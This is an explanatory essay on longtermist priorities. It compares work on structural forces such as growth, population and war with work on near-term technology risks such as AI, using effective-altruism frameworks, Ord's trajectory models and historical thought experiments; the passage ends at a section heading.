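# Should concern for the far future focus on long-run structural forces or on near-term technology risks?

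## The disagreement and the ideas behind it

People who want to help the far future disagree about where to start. A donor who cares about people living 10,000 years from now and has money for one project could fund research on making advanced AI systems safe, or could instead fund work on falling birth rates or efforts to prevent a war between great powers.

Each option could affect people 10,000 years from now through a different chain of events. AI that nobody can control might end human history this century. A shrinking population might mean fewer people and fewer new ideas for a very long time. A war between great powers could kill a large share of humanity and leave the survivors with worse institutions. These chains differ in how many steps they have, how well anyone understands the steps, and how soon the donor would find out that one of them had failed to happen.

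### Longtermism and existential risk

The donor is a longtermist. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe longtermism, roughly, as the belief that making the long-term future go better should be among our main moral priorities today. People who call for long-term thinking about climate or poverty usually mean a few decades, perhaps a century, but longtermists mean thousands or even millions of years. The philosopher William MacAskill bases the view on three premises, which Plant lists in a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe The Future*: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. The donor already accepts all three, but the third doesn't specify how to make those lives go better.

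Strong longtermism goes further, holding that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make this precise for the most important decisions people now face, such as how a society spends its money or how a person chooses a career. They argue that in those decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which starts about 100 years from now, and that most of its benefit falls there. Their case relies on how many people could live in the future. In the smallest of the six scenarios they tabulate, humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. With ten billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries, 10<sup>14</sup> people would still be to come, more than ten thousand for every person now alive.

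MacAskill prefers to promote the weaker claim in public. In a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), he explained that it is easier to be confident in the weaker claim and that, at present, the stronger claim recommends the same actions most of the time.

Existential risk is the danger longtermists discuss most. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord's shorter version, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research group Forethought,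 points out that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. A worldwide tyranny that never fell would qualify even with billions of people still alive. This would be an example of lock-in, where a regime or a set of values becomes fixed for a very long time.

Most actions do not have such lasting effects. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, Beckstead notes, someone else would have done so later. Edison's effect on the world's lighting therefore washed out, meaning that it faded until the world was as it would have been anyway. By contrast, other delegates might easily have written a different US Constitution, and the one they did write still constrains American government and is hard to amend. Beckstead classes it as a change in the world's trajectory, the path civilisation follows over time, which can be pictured as graphs of wealth, happiness, technology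 and so on. An existential catastrophe is the extreme case of a trajectory change. Whatever our donor picks has to have lasting effects like the Constitution's, or at least help prevent such a catastrophe.

### Two places to look

One camp focuses on structural forces, which are slow, society-wide drivers such as economic growth, population change and war. These act over decades or centuries and through many channels. They shaped every past century, and it would be odd if they stopped now. The other camp focuses on near-term technology risk, the danger that a specific technology, such as advanced AI or an engineered pathogen, causes lasting harm within the next few decades. Past centuries offer little record of such harm. Critics cite this lack of precedent as a reason to doubt the risk, but for proponents it is the whole reason to worry.

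People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, commonly compare such different problems using three factors. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, explains them in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*. Scale is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability, or solvability, is how readily extra work makes progress. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives. It matters because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so a problem with ten times the resources is roughly ten times harder to advance.

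With exact definitions the three factors multiply to give the good done per extra dollar. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines solvability as the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Here is a case with invented numbers:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving all of it | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
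| Share solved by doubling the spending | 10% | 10% |
| Present spending per year | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Rise in spending from an extra $1 million | 10% | 0.01% |
| Share solved by that $1 million | 1% | 0.001% |
| Good done by that $1 million | 10 units | 0.1 units |

The table treats progress as proportional to spending when the changes in spending are small. Although problem B is ten times bigger, the million does a hundred times more good on problem A. Even if doubling the spending would solve B completely, the million would still do ten times more good on A.

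Arguments for focusing on technology risks often take this form. Ord, for instance, argues that work on general forces for good gets tens of thousands of times more funding than work on specific existential risks, so even people who rate the general work fairly highly should give their own money to the specific work.

The arithmetic can mislead our donor when the problems being compared differ in breadth. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to beat a broad one, because one can draw the boundary around the promising part. For example, "malaria" looks better than "global health". "Engineered pathogens" will look better than "war" for the same reason, so a fair comparison would put it against an equally well-chosen part of war.

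The other weakness is the measure of scale. To compare different problems, 80,000 Hours had to decide how much of one benefit equals another, and in its rubric it counts a 0.01% cut in extinction risk as about as valuable as an extra $1 trillion of world output a year. The group calls these trade-offs extremely uncertain and concedes that its measures lag behind its current thinking. Someone who thinks growth helps future generations far more than the rubric assumes, or that it does harm by bringing dangerous technologies sooner, will rank the problems differently even if they accept all the spending figures.

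### Broad and targeted interventions

Suppose a doctor cures a child's blindness. The obvious benefit is that the child has a better life. But the child also grows into a more productive worker, the parents have more free time, and the people they deal with gain a little too. Beckstead calls these further consequences ripple effects. If they last long enough, they could outweigh the benefit the doctor intended.

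Beckstead builds on this by distinguishing two kinds of attempt to shape the far future. A broad intervention, such as better education for talented young people, relies on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. A targeted intervention aims at one specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. The two are ends of a spectrum, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls somewhere in the middle. In a talk from the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead described the choice as one between preparing for specific pivotal challenges and building humanity's capacity to deal with whatever challenges arise.

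If the best options are broad, ordinary good works may already be close to the best thing a longtermist can do, and research should focus on finding which of them have the most far-reaching effects. If the best options are targeted, the ordinary way of judging charity could be badly wrong. Beckstead did not claim to know which kind does more. The dissertation calls reducing existential risk potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future, partly because it works even for people who know very little about what that future will be like. For smaller changes of trajectory, Beckstead expected indirect methods, such as improving science or political systems, to do better because few such changes can be predicted. Several writers have defended broad work by imagining what altruists in 1500 or 1800 should have done.

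In *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?*, Robert Wiblin (2015) listed six things people might mean by "broad". The two most useful are the number of steps between an action and its intended effect, and the number of separate paths that lead there. In a 2015 comment on the post, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested using "direct" and "indirect" for the number of steps and keeping "narrow" and "broad" for the number of paths.

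The standard illustration, from the EA Forum's entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, compares bed nets with promoting peace. Bed nets save lives along one path with three steps: a charity distributes the net, a family hangs it up, and the net keeps mosquitoes off the sleepers. Promoting peace might lower existential risk through countless long sequences of events. So bed nets are direct and narrow, and promoting peace is indirect and broad. Wiblin's own list puts bed nets on the broader side because Wiblin had in mind a donor who buys them "with the goal of general human empowerment". An intervention is broad or narrow only relative to a goal, so the same net is narrow as a way of preventing malaria and broad as a way of improving the world in general.

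Separating steps from paths also shows where plans are fragile. If a path has five steps, each with an 80% chance of working, it succeeds about a third of the time. With ten independent paths like this, there is a 98% chance that at least one succeeds. Cotton-Barratt was therefore particularly suspicious of plans that are both indirect and narrow, because one mistake in the reasoning can make the whole plan fail.

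But the 98% figure depends on every chain ending in a good outcome. Wiblin complains that people who favour broad work usually ignore whether the final effects of their chains are positive, neutral or harmful. A plan with a hundred paths to faster growth is no use if faster growth turns out to be bad for survival. In practice, most plans mix the two types. For example, a campaign to reform education has to get one law changed before its effects can spread.

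The debate involves three separate distinctions. "Structural or technological" describes the source of the danger or benefit, "slow or fast" describes when it arrives, and "broad or targeted" describes how the donor's action is supposed to work. Much of the debate mistakenly groups structural with slow and broad, and technological with fast and targeted. Wiblin lists trying to stop a war between India and Pakistan as a narrower intervention. War is a structural force, but this work on it is targeted, and the danger could arrive within weeks. Similarly, training capable civil servants who might one day have to handle a dangerous technology is slow, broad work on a technology risk. An argument that broad work beats targeted work is therefore not an argument for working on birth rates rather than AI, and evidence that some technology is moving fast is not a reason for the donor to ignore war.

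### How much depends on caring about the far future

In 2022 two widely read bloggers noted that the longtermist label fits awkwardly on work to reduce near-term risks. One of them, Alexander, observed that the average biosecurity or nuclear project with longtermist funding aims to prevent a disaster in the next 10 to 30 years. Such a disaster would kill people now alive, so worrying about it doesn't require a theory about the far future. Alexander gave similarly near dates for AI, citing the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

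Matthew Yglesias made the same point from outside the movement, in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*. He imagines a charity worker who studies bed nets and discovers a new malaria parasite that is likely to wipe out humanity within a lifetime. The worker would have to persuade people that the parasite was real, but wouldn't have to convert them to the philosophy that had led the worker to study bed nets. Yglesias sees AI risk the same way. The claim that current research may lead to human extinction within 20 to 40 years is very controversial, but the dispute is about facts, and adding "we should try hard to stop that" doesn't make the claim more controversial.

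This seems right about whether to take such risks seriously, but less clearly right about whether to put them first, which is what a donor with one grant has to decide. Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tested the idea and concluded that ranking existential risks above other near-term causes may depend on valuing future generations. A commenter on Lifland's post offered an explanation. The first billion dollars spent on these risks probably does a great deal of good, but later donations might do 10 to 100 times less, and at that point someone who cares only about the present could reasonably prefer to fund malaria nets. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that, at least for governments, standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies preventing catastrophes without appealing to longtermism.

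Alexander looked for cases where longtermists and people who ignore the future would choose differently. In one, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth as much as preventing 100 million deaths, so someone who ignores the future is indifferent. A longtermist also counts all the generations who would never be born, and without hesitation chooses the chance to prevent the war. Alexander admitted to rigging the numbers to get this result, and doubted that real donors ever face such a choice.

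Yglesias takes a less contrived version from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Most people see a war that kills 99.9% of humanity as about as terrible as one that kills everyone, but longtermists see the second as far worse because the survivors of the first could rebuild. Longtermists therefore value refuges and recovery plans much more than other people do. One commenter on Alexander's post added that longtermists need the risk to fall to a low level and stay there, while people concerned with their own lifetimes only need to get through the next few decades.

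Alexander's other examples, tiny gains in growth and slow changes in values, bear directly on structural forces. Suppose a reform raised the yearly growth rate by a hundredth of a percentage point. After 30 years the economy would be 0.3% larger than without the reform, which nobody would notice. If the difference somehow lasted for 10,000 years, the economy would be 2.7 times as large as without it. Gradually changing a civilisation's values would likewise achieve little in one lifetime but possibly a great deal later. Alexander rarely saw longtermists work on either, except for its shorter-term effects, because most of them expected AI to end or transform civilisation within a century.

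In his reply, MacAskill called this agreement between the outlooks fragile, if it exists at all. It could end if AI progress slowed, or if researchers solved the technical problem of controlling AI and somebody then used the technology to lock in bad values. Our donor can justify a grant for AI safety, or for keeping the peace between great powers over the next 20 years, largely by the people it might save now. The case for funding small changes in growth or birth rates for the sake of people 10,000 years away depends much more on the far future, and it requires those changes to last.

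## Models of value: faster progress compared with lower extinction risk

Philosophers have built simple models to compare different kinds of lasting change. The earliest models compared the value of helping humanity reach a good future sooner with the value of making it more likely that humanity reaches one at all.

### Speed and safety

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) starts with the case for faster progress. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each star could support ten billion people, each century of delay in settling the supercluster would mean about 10<sup>23</sup> fewer lives, or more than ten trillion for each second. By this measure, a project that got humanity there one second earlier would do more good than almost any charity.

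But a delay loses only the value of the years it lasts, while extinction loses all future value. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody could realistically speed up or delay settlement by more than a few decades. Suppose a settled supercluster would produce the same value every year for a billion years. Arriving ten million years late would lose 1% of the total, the same expected loss as an extra percentage point of risk that humanity never arrives. Bostrom therefore argues that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth more than ten million years of delay, and that utilitarians should make such cuts "priority number one, two, three and four".

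This assumes that good lives add up, that later lives count about as much as earlier ones, and that it matters whether future people come to exist at all. Without the last assumption, the ranking can reverse. Bostrom estimated that, for someone who cares only about existing people, extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. That person might well prefer speed, because faster medical progress could keep people alive long enough to enjoy what comes next. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this view to AI far more capable than humans, counting only people alive today. If they have 40 years left on average and such AI would give them 1,400, building it at once rather than never raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

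Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, objects to the 2003 argument on other grounds. A big enough asteroid would leave nobody to settle space, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would remain and might settle it themselves. Barnett would accept a one-year delay to AI in return for a ten-percentage-point cut in extinction risk, but not a ten-year delay for a one-point cut. At the exchange rate in *Astronomical Waste*, a one-point cut would justify a delay a million times longer than the one Barnett rejects.

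Much of this dispute is about how good a future run by such AI systems would be. An AI civilisation would still be an existential catastrophe if it were worthless, but might not be if it thrived. Barnett also argues that nobody can predict the effects of a delay over billions of years. If that is right, it undermines every calculation of this type, including the ones that favour growth.

### Beckstead's adjustment

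Beckstead found it plausible that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up progress, but denied that this alone makes it the top priority, because Bostrom's comparison left out every other way of changing the trajectory. A society might settle on slightly worse values or a slightly worse political system and keep them permanently. Future people can usually fix the problems they inherit, but they may not recognize inherited bad values as a problem.

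Preventing extinction is worth more than making the future a millionth better, but the smaller improvement might take far fewer resources or be more neglected. Beckstead therefore proposed a wider principle of doing whatever most improves the future's trajectory, which includes preventing an existential catastrophe as one option.

In practice, this gives donors some reason to favour broad work, because small trajectory changes are so hard to foresee. For example, nobody who knew Jesus could have predicted how his life would affect the next 2,000 years.

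*Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom's reply that existential risk is most useful as a concept if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. Many civilisations that are good enough might also drift towards the best possible path, in which case the smaller differences wouldn't matter much.

*Beyond Existential Risk* disagrees and gives a case where minimising existential risk would be a mistake. Suppose governments could remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but this would make the future 5% less valuable at every later date. The gain would be about 1% of the future's value, which is less than the 5% lost. The example assumes that the 5% loss lasts forever, which is the hard part to establish for any real change short of extinction.

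### The future as an area under a curve

The mathematics for such comparisons comes from Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Picture a graph with time on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, v(t), the value humanity produces per year at time t. For a classical utilitarian, v(t) is the happiness minus the suffering at that time, but other people could include knowledge, art or equality. If humanity lasts T more years, the total value of its future is the area under the curve:

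V = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> v(t) dt = v<sub>avg</sub> × T

Here v<sub>avg</sub> is the average yearly value. The framework works only if value can be added up, at least roughly, and if each piece of value belongs to a particular time. It therefore can't represent the view that what matters is the average welfare of everyone who will ever live. Ord doesn't discount value for coming later.

Ord then defines four idealised changes, each small and permanent:

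- An **advancement** shifts the curve to the left, so that humanity reaches every later stage a little sooner.
- A **speed-up** squeezes the curve horizontally. With a 1% speed-up, humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.
- A **gain** lifts the curve by the same amount at every date. Saving a species might be a gain, if its value is proportional to how long it lasts.
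- An **enhancement** raises the curve by the same percentage at every date, as better values might if they became locked in.

An advancement shifts the curve left by d years, which removes the next d years, each worth roughly today's value v<sub>0</sub>. If the end date stays the same, d years are added at the end, each worth roughly the final value v<sub>end</sub>. Everything in between is the same as before, only earlier. The advancement is therefore worth about (v<sub>end</sub> − v<sub>0</sub>) × d.

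| Change | New curve | Added value, with a fixed end date | Scales with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by d years | v(t + d) | (v<sub>end</sub> − v<sub>0</sub>) × d | Final value minus present value |
| Speed-up by a factor s | v(s × t) | (v<sub>end</sub> − v<sub>avg</sub>) × (1 − 1/s) × T | Duration, and final value minus average value |
| Gain of g per year | v(t) + g | g × T | Duration |
| Enhancement by a factor e | e × v(t) | (e − 1) × v<sub>avg</sub> × T | Duration and average value |

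The formula for the value of an advancement does not include T, the length of time humanity lasts. Being a year ahead is a permanent change, but it is worth the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, unless a longer future also reaches a higher level of value.

Reducing near-term existential risk behaves like an enhancement. Ord treats the future after a catastrophe as worth roughly nothing, so raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%. The benefit is greater the longer humanity could last and the better its average year would be.

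### A worked example

Suppose humanity now produces 100 units of value a year, raises that steadily to 200 over the next 50 years, and holds it there until humanity ends a million years from now. Its whole future is worth about 200 million units.

If the end date is fixed, advancing all progress by one year replaces a year worth 100 units with one worth 200, which adds about 100 units. Cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points adds a ten-thousandth of the future's total value of 200 million units, or 20,000 units, which is 200 times as much.

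Advancing progress by more than a year doesn't close the gap. Skipping the whole 50-year climb would add only 2,500 units, because value stops rising after that. Ord thinks advancing progress by even one year might take something like a year's work by everyone alive, and he expects that even unusually effective projects would advance it by only days. In this example, a one-day advance is worth about a quarter of a unit.

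| Change | End date fixed | Progress brings the end forward |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing all progress by one year | +100 | −100 |
| Speeding up all progress by 1%, permanently | +25 | −2 million |
| Gain of 1 unit a year, permanently | +1 million | No change in timing |
| Enhancement of 1%, permanently | +2 million | No change in timing |
| Cutting extinction risk by 0.01 points | +20,000 | No change in timing |

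The speed-up adds so little with a fixed end because it only shortens the climb by six months, after which the curve is flat.

Advancements and speed-ups look much worse if they also bring humanity's end forward. Suppose humanity will one day invent something that destroys it. If all progress happens a year early, so does that invention. Humanity still skips a year at 100 but no longer gains a year at 200, so it is 100 units worse off. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song. With the 1% speed-up, the end comes almost 10,000 years early.

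An asteroid or the death of the sun would end humanity at a fixed time, while progress might bring forward an end caused by nuclear war or exhausted resources. Nobody knows which kind of end humanity will meet, but faster progress can be worthwhile even without certainty that the end is fixed. Ord calculates that if the final years would be ten times as good as the present, an advancement breaks even at a 10% chance of a fixed end. In the worked example, the final years are only twice as good, so the chance must be 50%.

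Progress might also raise or lower the risk of extinction directly, as in some economic models of growth. Even a 0.0001 percentage point change in risk is worth 200 units, twice as much as the year's advance itself.

The assumption that value levels off matters too. If value instead rises by one unit every year until a fixed end, the last year is worth about a million units, which is also about what a one-year advance adds. The whole future is worth about 500 billion, so the 0.01-point cut in risk adds 50 million, still 50 times as much as the advance.

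If value instead grows exponentially, at 1% a year, being a year ahead makes every later year 1% better. The advancement then acts as an enhancement, and is worth about 100 times as much as the risk cut. The two would be equal if growth were only 0.01% a year, but over a million years even that rate multiplies yearly value by about 10<sup>43</sup>. Ord doubts that intrinsic value can grow exponentially for so long. He suggests that the value of a civilisation spreading through space might follow a cubic curve, in which case the risk cut is worth about 25 times as much as the advancement. If progress also brings the end forward, the advancement loses a year at today's value, whatever the shape of growth.

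The same arithmetic applies to Barnett's replacement scenario. If the AI systems that destroyed humanity went on to create a future 90% as valuable as ours, a 0.01-point cut in that risk would be worth 2,000 units rather than 20,000. The cut would still be worth more than a year's progress unless their future were at least 99.5% as valuable as ours. This calculation is impersonal, whereas Barnett puts much more weight on people alive today.

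### From kinds of change to actions

In the table, a 1% enhancement is worth a hundred times as much as the risk cut, but donors can't simply choose to fund one. The sizes of the changes are invented, and the model doesn't identify any project that would produce them.

Ord explains why real examples are scarce. Most discoveries aren't gains, because someone else would have made them later. If a speed-up would have happened eventually anyway, causing it sooner is only an advancement. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably just made it happen earlier. The phonetic alphabet, which appeared only once, is a better candidate for a speed-up. An enhancement needs some reason why later generations wouldn't have made the same improvement, such as an approaching lock-in. Extinction easily meets this requirement because it is irreversible.

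A model can also strongly favor one priority over another without including any actions. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) multiplies the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century by how good the future would then be, as a share of the best feasible future. If these are 80% and 10%, adding a percentage point to the second does eight times as much good as adding one to the first. Closing 1% of the gap between the expected future and the best one does 36 times as much good as removing 1% of the risk. Across the other pairs that Forethought considers reasonable, this second ratio ranges from about 2 to 9,801.

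Forethought concedes that if its case for better futures fails, it probably fails on tractability. One company can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules on distant space or the rights of AI systems may need many governments to agree. If a grant could remove a share of extinction risk 36 times as large as the share of the gap it could close, work on better futures would lose its advantage.

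### Minimal and expansive longtermism

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) distinguish two views about how many kinds of action can do much for the far future. Minimal longtermists think that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should put significantly more resources into reducing existential risks from technologies such as nuclear weapons, AI and biotechnology. They can also think that nothing else reliably helps, that most everyday decisions have no bearing on the far future, and that 2% of world output would fund all the outstanding opportunities.

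Expansive longtermism is the view that there are many different ways to greatly improve the far future, and that far-future effects largely determine which option is best in nearly every decision. On this view, that would probably stay true for decades even if more than half of world output went towards the far future. Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard case for longtermism, even if correct, directly supports only the minimal version.

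A minimal longtermist can still fund work on structural forces, but has to justify it by its effect on those technological risks. Preventing a great-power war qualifies because it makes nuclear catastrophe less likely. Better education might also qualify, by producing better-informed voters and more capable scientists. Greaves and Tarsney find both routes plausible, but note that governments already pursue many such goals for other reasons, so one more grant may achieve little. Some indirect work is more neglected. They cite an estimate that bringing every country's health system up to international minimum standards would save more expected lives per dollar than bed nets on most of the risk figures considered, even counting only the reduced risk of extinction from pandemics.

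The case for economic growth is weaker. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that faster growth would leave people better off at every future date, which would make it a gain or an enhancement in Ord's terms. Greaves and Tarsney reply that extra wealth seems to add little to welfare beyond a certain point, and that the Earth can support only so many people. Faster growth would then mostly make value reach its plateau sooner, which is an advancement. They make an exception for settling space. Because the universe is expanding, fewer galaxies remain within reach each year, so settling space sooner could raise the plateau itself.

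The balance between targeted and broad work may also depend on how much people have already spent. Greaves and Tarsney imagine that the world spends $1 billion a year on existential risk and that doubling the budget always adds the same benefit. If another dollar currently does 10 times as much good there as it would in the hands of the very poor, the ideal budget is about 0.25% of world output. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the ideal is about 71%. Even a budget that large needn't all go to narrow safety projects such as asteroid tracking and AI safety research. Returns to these projects might fall quickly, leaving good government, a healthy economy and an educated public as the best remaining ways to lower the risk. Even a donor who cared only about existential risk would then turn to structural forces once the best targeted projects had enough money.

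Expansive longtermists don't have to wait for that. Growth, population size, schooling and norms of tolerance probably make some difference to the far future, because the reasons to expect good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel exactly. With enough at stake, a small change in any of them could be worth a great deal. For example, a permanently larger population would be an enhancement if additional happy lives make the future better. Greaves and Tarsney call this reasoning the many levers argument and judge it suggestive but inconclusive. It is of limited use to our donor because it doesn't show which direction of change is better. There are reasons to think faster growth would be good for the far future and reasons to think it would be bad, so a grant for growth remains risky however much is at stake.

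## Thought experiments about altruists in the past

One way to decide what to focus on is to ask what an altruist in 1500 or 1800 should have done to benefit people living today. Several writers have considered this, and most conclude that the altruist should have ignored particular threats and inventions and supported things like peace, science and education.

This is the historical test, which judges a way of choosing priorities by what it would have recommended to people in the past and how that would have turned out. As an argument for broad work, it goes like this:

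1. An altruist centuries ago who bet on a specific threat or technology would almost certainly have bet wrongly.
2. The same altruist could have done real good by strengthening general capacities, such as knowledge, peace and good institutions.
3. We are about as ignorant of the coming centuries as that altruist was of the centuries up to now.
4. So we should strengthen general capacities too, and leave specific threats to people who will understand them better.

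The argument depends on the claim that broad work would have succeeded, which is easy to overlook because it seems obvious to us, looking back on the last 500 years. If altruists in 1500 would have failed at everything they tried, their failure with specific bets gives us no reason to prefer broad ones.

### Six imagined altruists

The EA Forum's entry on broad and narrow interventions traces the idea to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who wrote the first half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). Smart asks whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb or automation, and whether we can foresee the technology of the next century. Both men thought hard about where society was heading, but neither knew the physics needed to foresee the bomb.

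Smart's conclusion is narrower than the historical test. He was answering the charge that utilitarians would let millions starve today for the sake of future generations, and he replied that the future is so hard to foresee that only a madman would sacrifice the present "in a big way" for it. That rules out atrocities in the name of Utopia, but our donor isn't proposing to sacrifice the present in that way. Smart also thought that the remote effects of most actions fade like ripples on a pond, but he made an exception for a statesman considering nuclear war. If there were even a small chance that the war would destroy the human race, the statesman would have to consider effects millions of years away. Smart made a similar exception for space flights to planets whose microbes might be deadly to life from Earth.

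Beckstead (2013) imagines an altruist in 1500 who reads a novelist's description of something like a telephone and decides to help future people communicate over long distances as effectively as possible. The altruist knows far too little to draft useful designs. Beckstead thinks it would make more sense to become a teacher, or to fight political and religious threats to science, and let later generations work out the telephone.

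For the telephone story to work, future people must want the technology if it is possible at all, they must be vastly better at creating it, and there must be no very effective way to work on it directly now. Beckstead invented the story for a discussion of people who would pursue any chance, however tiny, of an infinitely good outcome. It was meant to suggest that even they should mostly help humanity survive and flourish, since later generations would be better at finding infinite value, if any exists. Because the example concerns a benefit that can wait, it doesn't carry over to a danger that might kill everyone before those more capable generations are born.

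Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, imagines an effective altruist in 1800. This person lacks most of modern economics, game theory, biology and probability theory, and would "almost certainly get it wrong" when picking the specific issue that would matter most centuries later. Tomasik doubts that we would do much better at looking more than a few decades ahead. But the altruist might have guessed correctly that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that help everyone gain from cooperation would be important.

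Tomasik prefers such aims because specific projects tend to switch between looking good and looking bad as one learns more about them. Safer seat belts prevent injuries, but the people they save eat meat, which is bad for chickens. Safer cars might also lead to more driving and more parking lots, so that fewer wild animals live short, painful lives. Tomasik counts this as a benefit, but more driving also worsens climate change. If a project is about as likely to do harm as good, its expected value is close to zero, however large its effects. Tomasik therefore defends broad work as the best way to get an expected value well above zero, not just as a way of playing safe.

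Branwen (2014), in *Optimal existential risk reduction investment*, applies the argument to existential risk. He imagines an Englishman in 1500 who decides that nothing matters more than preventing the destruction of humanity, and spends his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse. This would have seemed less eccentric then than it does now. According to UnHerd, Albrecht Dürer made his woodcut of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse in 1498, two years before people expected the world to end.

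Branwen judges the Englishman's research worthless unless it happened to produce arguments for atheism. The Englishman could instead have worked, invested or made scientific discoveries, adding a little to the growth that eventually paid for vaccines and rockets. Branwen doesn't oppose spending on existential risk, and tentatively suggests raising that spending gradually as the world gets richer.

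The economist Tyler Cowen is less sure that the question has an answer. In *Effective altruism in 1400*, a post on Marginal Revolution, a reader asks what a rich person in 1400 who had learned the principles of effective altruism would have funded, and what would actually have been best. Cowen first suggests sending money to Henry IV, who put down a rebellion that January, because England went on to have the Industrial Revolution and Shakespeare wrote some great plays about the period. "I think you can see the problem," Cowen adds, since nobody in 1400 could have foreseen either.

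Cowen then tries to think like a rational altruist of the time, and wonders about revising early versions of the Poor Laws. A contemporary adviser might have helped, but the theologian Alan of Lynn would perhaps have recommended paying for book indexes, his main interest. Another theologian, Jean Gerson, was trying to end the Great Schism, in which rival popes claimed to lead the Church. Cowen doesn't decide whether that was a good cause. The post ends by alluding to Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier who supposedly said it was too early to judge the French Revolution.

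MacAskill's version, in *What We Owe The Future*, is about a highly educated person in 1500 who tries to make the long-term future go well. This person would never have considered that the Earth might stay habitable for a billion years, or that the universe might be enormous and almost entirely uninhabited. The example shows how many important issues can fail to occur to someone at all. This is a worse kind of ignorance than getting a probability wrong, because nothing prompts a correction.

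*The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Button Issues, objects that MacAskill is almost certainly wrong about time. An educated person in 1500 was probably a devout Christian, Muslim or Hindu who believed in an immortal soul, and would have found it unambitious to hope that humanity would last a few billion years. People in 1500 already had a view about what mattered most in the very long run, and for many it was salvation.

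### The advantage of hindsight

Broad aims look good in these stories partly because the writers chose them after seeing how history went. The writers still do not agree on which aims succeeded. Branwen picks economic growth. Tomasik does not count growth or technology as reliably good aims, because faster technology might do more harm than good. In a 2013 talk that Tomasik summarises, Beckstead argued that growth is very likely positive, and quoted the economist Benjamin Friedman's view that rising living standards usually foster tolerance and democracy. Tomasik accepts that growth has these benefits but doubts whether they outpace the dangers it hastens. Imagining an altruist in 1800 does not settle this dispute, since the writers are already looking at the same history.

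The choice of altruist also matters. A sincere longtermist in Europe in 1100 who wanted to save as many souls as possible, including those of people not yet born, might have backed a crusade to put the Holy Land under Christian rule, believing that benefits lasting for eternity easily justified the loss of some lives now.

Or consider an altruist in 1960 who fears nuclear war but sees no way to make the United States and the Soviet Union disarm. Looking for a more tractable problem whose effects last thousands of years, this person chooses radioactive waste and reactor meltdowns, and spends a career blocking nuclear power stations. Utilities would probably have burned more coal instead, which kills far more people per unit of electricity and warms the climate.

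These two examples support the historical test less than they seem to. Both altruists made specific bets that now look bad, but the altruist of 1100 would have gone wrong with broad aims too, because most educated Europeans then would have taken spreading wisdom to mean spreading the faith. Cowen's theologians are a milder case of the same problem. Both were doing broad work by the standards of 1400, since indexes of books spread knowledge and ending the Schism would have been a victory for peace and cooperation. Yet hardly anyone now cites either project as the best use of money that year.

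The test also tends to compare specific projects with broad aims. Authors count research on the Devil as a failure because it achieves nothing, and promoting peace in 1800 as a success because peace is good. But it was easy to know then that peace was important, since Immanuel Kant had published *Perpetual Peace* five years earlier. An altruist needed a project that would have made peace more likely, and the Napoleonic Wars went on until 1815. A fair comparison would set the Devil research against a particular peace society or school, and most of those probably had little lasting effect either.

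Even growth may not prove a success in the end, since it gave us hydrogen bombs as well as vaccines. If some invention destroys humanity this century, the Englishman who took Branwen's advice will have very slightly hastened our extinction. The historical test also has a selection effect, because only survivors can run it. Ignoring the risk of extinction will therefore seem to have been harmless in whichever century they look back on.

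### Changing the motive and nothing else

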